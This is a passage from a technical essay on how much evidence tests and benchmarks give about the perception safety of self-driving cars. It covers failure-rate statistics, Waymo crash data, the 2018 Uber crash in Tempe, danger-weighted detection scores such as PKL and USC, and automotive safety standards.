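At that rate no car would ever misread a sign. But suppose a tenth of the errors come from glare, which spoils all 30 images of one sign in 1,000. The error rate per image is still 1%, but the car now misreads at least one sign in 1,000. With *c* for the share of signs affected by glare and *V* for the chance that the vote fails on any other sign, the overall chance is

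$$c+(1-c)V.$$

More images make *V* smaller but leave *c* unchanged. To reduce *c*, the developer has to address glare, for example by using a camera that handles bright light better.

At about 242 signs an hour, a system that misreads one sign in a million would make one such error in roughly 4,100 hours of driving. A private driver might not experience that in ten years, but a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would misread two or three signs daily. A perfect GTSRB score shows only that the failure rate is at most 0.7% of signs, so it can't rule out 1.7 misread signs an hour. Even that limit assumes that the signs on the road resemble those in the test.

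### How long a direct test would take

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked whether testing could confirm the reliability that aircraft need. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, it runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

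A target of one failure in a billion hours is less extravagant than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A critical system that fails at that rate has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in the fleet during that time, and each aircraft has many such systems.

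Developers normally repair the faults they find, but the common bugs appear early and the rarer ones that remain take ever longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

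Repairs also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't. The same problem arises whenever a developer retrains a neural network to correct an error, because retraining can change the network's answer to any image.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. After one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

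Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it within 20% with 95% confidence, developers would need to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2=96$ deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't use test drives to show that the death rate is low before they sell the cars.

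### Prior evidence

These calculations treat a system as if nobody knew anything about it before the test. Engineers usually do know something, for instance that an earlier version worked well. A Bayesian argument expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach and derive the probability that a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will survive another *t*:

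$$R(t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

The numbers *a* and *b* represent the engineer's belief before testing. In the simplest case, *a* is 1, and a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another $b+t_0$ hours. The prior belief then counts exactly like *b* hours of testing without failure. With no prior knowledge, *b* is zero, so 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of another 1,000.

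If the target is an even chance of lasting a million hours without failure, and the developer can test for only 1,000, then the prior belief *b* has to be worth 999,000 hours. Nearly all of the confidence therefore comes from before the test. This is acceptable if the engineer can justify such a strong belief, but Littlewood and Strigini see that as the difficulty.

A good development process is one possible justification. If a company has used the same process for *n* products and all of them met the target, the probability that the next one will too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, assuming no other knowledge. After ten successes out of ten, the probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product misses the target. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software.

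A benchmark can supply only a little prior evidence. Even if the roads matched GTSRB exactly, a perfect score would contribute just 421 of the 3 million sign encounters needed to put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. Bayesian arguments are useful mainly because the engineer must state how much of the confidence comes from sources other than the benchmark.

### Redundant sensors

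Another reply is that a car can use more than one sensor. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Showing that each sensor misses no more than one in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 failure-free encounters per sensor, compared with about 3 million for a direct test of the pair.

The whole saving depends on the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examine the same idea in software, where several teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But the true rate might be once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would then most likely show no joint failure, and the engineer could easily take this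 as confirmation of independence.

In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every version, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other.

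The same can happen with sensors. Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, perhaps because of fog, and each sensor misses 10% of the pedestrians in these and none in the others. Each sensor then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, as before. Even if their misses in fog are independent of each other, both miss the pedestrian in

$$0.01\times0.1\times0.1=0.0001$$

of all encounters, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate calculated from the overall figures, though still ten times better than either sensor alone.

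Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence that using several versions of a program brings some gain in reliability. Cameras and lidars differ more than two programs written for the same task. A lidar emits its own laser pulses, which darkness doesn't affect, so adding one to a camera should help a great deal at night. A developer can therefore expect a benefit from redundancy, but can't calculate its size by multiplying the two error rates, because some conditions affect both sensors, such as a parked van that hides a child.

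### Simulated encounters

Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. In importance sampling, the developer simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If situation *x* has a probability of $f(x)$ on the road and $g(x)$ in the simulator, the estimated failure rate from *N* runs is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

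where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in run *i* and 0 otherwise. A failure in a situation that the simulator makes 1,000 times too common therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out against low sun in one encounter out of 10,000. After 300 simulated encounters of this kind without a failure, the failure rate in them is below 1%, so they add less than one in a million to the overall failure rate. On the road, a car would need about 3 million encounters to meet 300 of this kind.

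The estimate depends on an accurate frequency and a realistic simulation. If low sun is ten times as common as the developer thinks, its contribution to the failure rate could be ten times as high. If the simulated glare is too weak, the 300 clean runs are little evidence of how the system handles real glare. The estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however often it causes failures on the road. Simulation works best for known dangers whose frequency the developer can measure, and the developer needs road data for the rest.

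Butler and Finelli considered a related shortcut, running tests faster than real time. If each test took a tenth of a second, showing that a system meets the aircraft target would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and 1.1 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. They add that someone must check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than running the program. A simulator avoids that problem because the position of each simulated pedestrian is already known.

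### Injuries as a guide to deaths

Less serious events are more common, so they are easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, about 70 times the number of deaths. A fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury, which is a realistic distance for a test programme.

Deaths can be inferred from injuries only if the ratio between them is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. Figures published by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, suggest that it may not be. Compared with its estimates for human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury but 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The reduction also varied by type of crash. It was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for those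 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another.

Injury rates are weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries, because the number of deaths per 100 injuries can vary with a fleet's mix of crashes. In Waymo's case, injury rates would have understated the reduction in severe crashes. But another system might avoid many minor collisions and still fail to see pedestrians at high speed.

### What driverless fleets have shown

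When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project later became Waymo, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their limit applies only to miles without a death. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its published rates don't show whether the fleet drove that far without a death.

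The serious-injury figures are still strong evidence. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or worse. It had 55 fewer, or about three. With three events, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 7.8, or 0.03 per million miles. That is roughly a seventh of the human rate, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

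Besides chance, the comparison depends on which crashes get reported and on where and when the cars drive. Until June 2025, American rules required companies to report even light contact between a driverless car and something else. The threshold is now closer to the one for police reports, but human drivers often don't report crashes to the police. To allow for this, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes overall, but not the rate for serious injuries. It also adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

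The most recent peer-reviewed rates cover fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues from Waymo, analyses 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper from the same team found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles.

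In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's rate of such crashes in driverless operation was 68% lower than human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. The judgements are subjective, the mileage comes from Waymo, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but the result agrees in direction with Waymo's own analysis.

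Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in those reports. Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024 alone, so the rule of three gives an upper limit for that year of 7.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is about seven times the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so a year without a fatal crash in a fleet of that size was still weak evidence about deaths.

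Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars, across all companies that file reports, with the mix for human-driven cars. This can show whether a type makes up an unusually large share of driverless crashes, but not whether a fleet crashes too often overall.

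Crash rates also describe the whole system. A detector may miss a cyclist in several images without causing a crash, because another sensor detects her or the car is already slowing down. Waymo's crash record therefore doesn't show its detector's error rate per image, and a developer can't apply that record to another car with the same KITTI score.

The record also does not automatically apply to Waymo's own next release. The company assesses each software release before using it, so the 271 million miles come from a series of systems, and nearly all of those miles were driven in places with hardly any snow. For a new release in a snowy city, those miles are prior evidence in Littlewood and Strigini's sense, and their weight depends on how similar the new software and roads are to the earlier ones.

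## Perception errors in crashes and scores that weigh errors by danger

Data from a single crash can sometimes show which part of a car failed, which a fleet's crash rate can't. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software detected and decided in the last six seconds before the crash.

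### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software, which combined data from lidar, radar and cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. It was dark, but the street lights were on. There was no crosswalk nearby. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, and was roughly 110 metres away when its radar first detected the woman.

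| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
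| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane, and it treated objects in the class "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions in its next prediction. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after each change of class the software treated her as a new object with no known movement.

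The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions even when it reclassified the object.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to increase the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. The software then held back from braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the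 software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The braking limits make it possible to estimate how much each delay mattered. If braking builds up at a rate *j* to a maximum *a*, it takes $t_r=a/j$ seconds to reach full strength, and the car's stopping distance from speed *v* is

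$$d=v\,t_r-\frac{j\,t_r^3}{6}+\frac{\left(v-\tfrac12 j\,t_r^2\right)^2}{2a}.$$

With Uber's limits and a speed of 19.9 m/s, this gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. The car was that far from the point of impact about 2.3 seconds before the crash. Until then it could have stopped within those limits, and by then it had been tracking the woman for more than three seconds. When the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres remained. Braking immediately under the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. On these estimates, the wrong predictions did more harm than the one-second delay.

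A car doesn't have to stop to avoid a pedestrian who is still walking. Uber had switched off Volvo's standard emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this system on, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

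Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian at about 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. Both companies were testing their own products, so these results are weaker evidence than the recorded timeline.

The detector was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

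### How single-image scores would treat the Tempe images

For nearly the whole approach, the software was tracking an object where the woman was. A score that checks only location would therefore have counted most of the images as correct if the boxes were accurate enough, but the NTSB's timeline doesn't show whether they were. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test. It requires each predicted box to cover the real object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. It doesn't require the correct class, because a car should avoid hitting any object.

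KITTI's score does depend on the class, so it would have counted every image as wrong. But it would also have given zero to a detector that labeled the woman a bicycle throughout, even though the software would then have kept her earlier positions. A detector that alternated between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" would have been right half the time, but the software would have discarded her earlier positions at every change. A score that adds up results from single images can't show the effect of these changes.

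KITTI's size limit would also have excluded from the score nearly all the images recorded while the car could still have stopped within Uber's limits. With KITTI's camera, a person 1.7 metres tall reaches the moderate level's minimum of 25 pixels at about 48 metres, and the car did not come that close until about 2.5 seconds before impact.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that scoring single images has limits. A tracker that remembers an object can compensate for a miss in one image. But boxes that are close enough to be safe in each of two successive images can still give the wrong speed, and the resulting plan can cause a collision a moment later.

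### Later cases and open investigations

A driverless car's software can also misclassify a collision after it has happened. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. A test of pedestrian detection on street images would not cover this error.

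The cause is less clear in four Tesla crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or dust with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software switched on. One of them killed a pedestrian. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 to examine whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond to it. Opening an investigation does not establish that the cameras or the detector caused the crashes.

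In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The recall alone does not prove a detection error, because a car can detect a bus correctly and still wrongly decide to pass it. Telling a detection error from a planning error requires data like those from Tempe, which show what the software detected and what it then planned.

### Two misses with the same average precision

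Suppose a test set contains 100 cars and 100 pedestrians. Detector A finds everything except a car parked 60 metres away in another lane. Detector B finds everything except a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. Neither raises a false alarm. Under KITTI's 40-level rule, A has an AP of 97.5% for cars and 100% for pedestrians, and B has the reverse. The mean over the classes, known as mAP, is 98.75% for both. (KITTI itself would not count a car 60 metres away at its moderate level, so the example assumes a benchmark without that limit.)

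The danger depends on how far the car needs to stop. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres per second. With one second to react and braking of 7 m/s², the stopping distance is

$$13.9\times1+\frac{13.9^2}{2\times7}\approx 27.7\text{ metres}.$$

Even if the parked car were in the same lane, detector A would have another 32 metres, or 2.3 seconds, to find it. The moving car would reach the pedestrian in less than 0.9 seconds, before the assumed reaction time was over. A computer can react faster than that, but even if the brakes come on fully after 0.2 seconds, the car hits her at about 29 km/h. If detector B takes half a second longer to find her, the impact speed is about 46 km/h.

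False alarms that differ in danger can also get similar scores. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a detector that always reports an imaginary car directly ahead gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 metres behind. The first error could make the self-driving car brake for no reason, while the second probably wouldn't affect its driving.

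### Scoring the change in the plan

Philion and colleagues measure an error by how much it changes where the car would go. They first train a neural network planner that takes a map and the boxes around all objects from the past two seconds, and predicts the car's position over roughly the next four seconds in quarter-second steps. For each step, it assigns a probability to every 30-centimetre square on a grid.

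They then run the planner twice, once with the true boxes and once with the detector's. If $p_\Delta(x)$ is the probability that the car will be in square *x* after time $\Delta$ given the true boxes, and $q_\Delta(x)$ is the same probability given the detected boxes, the score is

$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta}\sum_x p_\Delta(x)\,\ln\frac{p_\Delta(x)}{q_\Delta(x)}.$$

PKL stands for planning KL-divergence, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PKL is zero if the two plans are the same, and higher values are worse.

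A simplified case with one time step and two possible positions shows how the PKL works. With the true boxes, the planner gives a 90% probability that the car will stop before the pedestrian and 10% that it will drive on. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities are reversed, and the PKL is $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln(1/9)\approx1.76$. If missing the parked car only changes the probability of driving on from 90% to 91%, the PKL is about 0.0006. The two misses have the same effect on mAP, but their PKL differs by a factor of about 3,000.

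Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes and compared it with NDS, the dataset's own score, which averages mAP with a measure of how accurate the matched boxes are. When they removed five vehicles from each scene, NDS hardly depended on which ones, but PKL became worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. They also asked people to judge scenes in which PKL disagreed with standard scores, and people sided with PKL 79% of the time. This shows that PKL fits human intuition about danger better than the standard scores do, but not that detectors with a better PKL cause fewer collisions.

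*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compares PKL with mAP for three detectors on nuScenes. Overall, the two scores rank the detectors in the same order, but they diverge in heavy traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. The table shows two of the detectors.

| Recording car | MEGVII: mAP | MEGVII: PKL | Noah: mAP | Noah: PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
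| Standing still | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Slowest group of moving scenes | 0.51 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 1.15 |

MEGVII's mAP is almost the same whether the car is standing still or moving slowly, but its PKL is ten times worse when the car moves. A missed object matters less if the car is going to stay still. Noah has a clear lead in mAP, but not in PKL when the car is standing still.

### When the planner is wrong

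PKL depends on the planner that researchers choose. If a planner ignored pedestrians, a detector could miss every one of them and still get a perfect PKL. The most likely position predicted by Philion and colleagues' planner was on average 1.27 metres from where the car really went, an error that can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. The planner also has no destination, so at an intersection it may not predict correctly whether the car will turn left or right. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* suggests giving it the route.

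The PKL also depends on the planner's inputs. Philion and colleagues' planner has eight input layers, three for the map and five for the boxes at five points in time, and none shows an object's class. In Tempe, such a planner would have received much the same boxes whether the software classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". If the boxes were accurate, the PKL would have been close to zero, even though the changing classes were ruining Uber's predictions. A PKL calculated with Uber's own planner might have shown the problem.

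PKL also assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the few seconds the metric covers. This makes the calculation manageable, but in reality a pedestrian may jump back, and the driver behind may brake.

The planner's final output also does not always show how much an error affected planning. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore measures the change in the planner's costs, the penalties it assigns to possible movements. In one example, the PKL was −0.802 and the cost-based score, TIP, was −115.42, but the scales differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. In other examples, the scores also disagree about whether a false alarm matters. Without collision data, these disagreements don't show which score is right.

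Storms, Mori and Peters (2023), in *SURE-Val*, argue that PKL is valid only for the planner used to calculate it, and that researchers have rarely checked any definition of a "relevant" object. They propose testing a definition by deleting every object it classes as irrelevant from recorded scenes, then having a network predict how the car moved. If those objects were irrelevant, the prediction errors should have the same distribution as when the objects are left in.

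As a check, they tested a deliberately bad rule on nuScenes that deleted all vehicles within two metres of the line straight ahead of the car. This removed only 5% of the objects, but a statistical test detected the change in the errors. Their own rule, based on worst-case braking and acceleration, removed 10% of the objects without the test detecting a change. This supports their rule for ordinary traffic, but it is weaker evidence for rare dangers, because wrongly deleting one child in 10,000 scenes would hardly change the distribution of errors over the whole dataset.

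### Weights for collision time and injury

Other researchers replace the planner with explicit formulas for danger. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) predict how the car and every real object will move for slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop. If the detector has missed an object that would come within a calculated safety distance, they estimate how bad a collision would be from the impact speed and the type of road user. They multiply the score for that image by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for a probable death. Missing one person in mortal danger therefore reduces the score to zero, however many distant cars the detector finds.

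They illustrate the method with a KITTI recording, but had to increase the speeds in it to create a collision. Recordings of normal driving contain few situations in which a missed object would have led to a crash, so a danger-weighted score on such data may depend on a handful of images.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, simplify this approach and add errors in lane detection. Their weight for a missed object is its criticality multiplied by the severity of a possible collision. For an object on a collision course, criticality depends on the time to collision, *TTC*, in seconds:

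$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{3(TTC-2.5)}}.$$

Criticality is about 0.99 at a *TTC* of one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Pedestrians can change direction suddenly, so their criticality is always 1 within a radius of four seconds' walk, or about five to six metres. The pedestrian in the example above is 12 metres away, outside that radius. With the formula for *TTC*, her criticality would be 0.99.

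For pedestrians, severity comes from a model based on real accidents. At an impact speed *V* of 50 km/h and an age *A* of 40, the probability of death is

$$P=\frac{e^{-8.0941+0.0012V^2+0.0525A}}{1+e^{-8.0941+0.0012V^2+0.0525A}}\approx 5\%.$$

A similar formula gives an 80% probability of serious injury. Gamerdinger and colleagues convert these probabilities into a severity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the weight they give to missing the pedestrian. When they combine all the objects in a scene, the worst miss counts 16 times as much, and the second worst four times as much, as each of the others.

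The parked car reveals a weakness in the metric's second criticality formula, which is meant to include near misses and takes the larger of two values. One value falls as the time until the closest encounter increases, and the other falls as the distance at that moment increases. If the car will pass the parked vehicle 3.5 metres away, the time value is below 0.01 but the distance value is 0.95. Taken literally, the formula makes the parked car nearly as critical as the pedestrian, even though it is 60 metres away in another lane. Only the severity term could then distinguish failing to detect the parked car from failing to detect the pedestrian.

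Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated accidents, and report that it identifies dangerous errors that conventional scores miss. The accident data support the severity formula for pedestrians. The factors 16 and 4 are a judgement about how much worse the worst error is, and different factors could change which detector scores best.

### Boxes that end too far away

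A detector can also find an object but place it too far away. In the earlier KITTI example, the undersized box had the same IoU whether its rear was in the right place or half a metre too far away.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, describe a score called USC that distinguishes between the two. It multiplies two numbers. One is the share of the real object's outline, as seen from the approaching car, that the predicted box covers. The other compares distances to the nearest point and to the left and right visible corners. With $g_i$ for the true distances and $d_i$ for the predicted ones,

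$$\text{USC}=\frac{\text{area of outline covered}}{\text{area of true outline}}\times\left(\prod_{i=1}^{3}\min\!\left(1,\frac{g_i}{d_i}\right)\right)^{1/3}.$$

The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its explanation requires "min". Suppose the real car's rear is ten metres ahead and the camera is 1.65 metres above the road. The box with the correct rear scores 0.72, and the box that starts half a metre too far away scores 0.63. Boxes that are too close or too large lose no points. A detector could therefore get a perfect USC by placing every box directly in front of its own car, but that car would never move. To prevent this, Liao and colleagues average USC with the usual nuScenes score and call the result NDS-USC.

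Of nine detectors compared on nuScenes, PGD (cameras) and BEVFusion (cameras and lidar) did well on conventional scores but worse on USC. A developer who chose by mAP alone could therefore pick a detector that more often places objects too far away.

Liao and colleagues also built a version of IoU for use in training. It gives each point on the real object a weight of

$$\left(\frac{\text{distance to the object's centre}}{\text{distance to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

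If *α* is 2 and the rear of a five-metre car is ten metres ahead, a point at the rear gets a weight of 1.56 and a point at the front gets 0.69. Further training with this measure raised PGD's NDS-USC from 64.19% to 65.36% and its mAP from 46.86% to 47.62%. These small gains show that a detector can place boxes more safely without losing accuracy.

The same measure had a larger effect in a test of shared sensors at an intersection near Munich. For objects visible from the car, adding roadside lidar to the car's own lidar raised the mAP from 56.98% to 67.49%. When Liao and colleagues replaced ordinary IoU with the weighted version, the scores were 55.09% without roadside lidar and 55.76% with it, so nearly all of the gain disappeared. They conclude that the combined system often placed objects slightly too far from the car.

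### Recorded drives and closed-loop simulation

All these scores rest on assumptions about which errors are dangerous, and testing those assumptions requires real or simulated collisions. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish open-loop from closed-loop testing. In an open-loop test, such as KITTI, the recording stays the same whatever the software does, while in a closed-loop test the car's actions change what happens next. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash was closed-loop, so it could show that a slower car would have given the woman time to walk clear.

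Open-loop tests have the advantage of giving every detector the same real sensor data. A closed-loop simulator usually has to generate the sensor data, and Hoss and colleagues warn that the way sensors interact with their surroundings is hard to reproduce. In their 2021 review, they still considered it an open problem to test perception in a way that takes safety into account.

Liao and colleagues report one of the few direct checks, from an earlier study in which they compared detectors' scores with how often a simulated car using those detectors collided. The table shows the strength of the correlation, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring it gives the share of the variation in collision rates that a straight-line fit on the scores accounts for.

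| Score | Correlation with collision rate | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 49% |
| NDS | 0.806 | 65% |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 | 66% |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 86% |

Even mAP correlates fairly strongly with collisions. It doesn't distinguish dangerous misses from harmless ones, but a detector that makes fewer errors overall usually makes fewer dangerous ones too. USC alone correlates barely better than NDS. Combining the two gives the strongest correlation, presumably because NDS covers missed objects and false alarms while USC covers badly placed boxes.

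The reliability of these numbers depends on how many detectors the team compared. With ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.71 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and from about 0.12 to 0.92 for mAP. Because both scores describe the same detectors, the overlap does not rule out a real difference, but ten detectors would be too few to measure it precisely. The team designed the score it was testing, so a simulation by other researchers with a different planner would be a valuable check. A collision rate also does not count needless braking, which a score could encourage by favouring boxes placed too close.

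Liao and colleagues also used their weighted IoU to train SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell by about 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. These were open-loop results on nuScenes recordings, so a "collision" means that the planned path crosses the recorded position of another road user, who can't react. The result shows that better-placed boxes can lead to better plans, but not that a real car would crash 30% less often.

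They go further in an estimate for the intersection with roadside sensors. They start from 5.48 collisions a year in traffic that includes automated cars and assume that collisions fall in proportion to the improvement in the weighted detection score. That score rises by 7.5 points when cars with cameras and lidar also use the roadside sensors. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, a typical variation of 5 points between detectors, and $\sqrt{\mu}$ as the variation in collisions around a yearly average of *μ*, the predicted reduction is

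$$0.8\times\frac{\sqrt{\mu}}{5}\times7.5=1.2\sqrt{\mu}.$$

For 5.48 collisions, the formula predicts that 2.81 would be prevented and about 2.67 would remain. Liao and colleagues note that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulations and long-term field studies. One problem is that $\sqrt{\mu}$ describes how much the number of collisions varies by chance from year to year, not how much it differs between detectors. The formula also fails at low collision rates. It predicts that the roadside sensors would prevent every collision at a rate of 1.44 a year, and 1.2 collisions at a rate of one a year.

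## What safety standards and regulators ask for as evidence

Scores that weight errors by how dangerous they are are still research tools. A company that wants to sell a self-driving car works from industry standards and the law, which contain little about scores. They mostly require a documented link from each hazard to the data and tests that address it.

### Four standards

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a loose camera cable or a memory error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Higher ratings require stricter development. The standard assumes that engineers can specify what every component must do. Hoss and colleagues report that this assumption is a major obstacle for perception. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, except by pointing to a set of training images, so tests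 of perception are always incomplete.

A car can also cause harm when nothing is broken. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions because its developers had designed it to do so. ISO 21448 covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as bad weather or poor reflections, and can then use them as test scenarios. The 2019 version covered systems that a driver must supervise, and the full 2022 standard covers all levels of automation. An annex to the 2019 version lists points to check in perception, but Hoss and colleagues note that it does not specify the tests.

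ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers machine learning. Under it, a dataset needs its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance, much like a physical part of the car. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply it. All five authors work at Qualcomm, which sells driver-assistance chips to carmakers, so they know the practice but also have a commercial interest in it.

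UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, covers the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a manufacturer that claims acceptable perception must report at least the rates of missed objects and false alarms. The manufacturer can add other measures and decides how to test.

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the cause determines which standards apply. If the camera's lens heater failed, the failure falls under ISO 26262. If the camera worked but the light was too low for the detector, it falls under ISO 21448. If the training data also had too few people in low light, ISO/PAS 8800 applies as well. The company's argument that it has dealt with all these causes belongs in the safety case.

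### One requirement, from hazard to road

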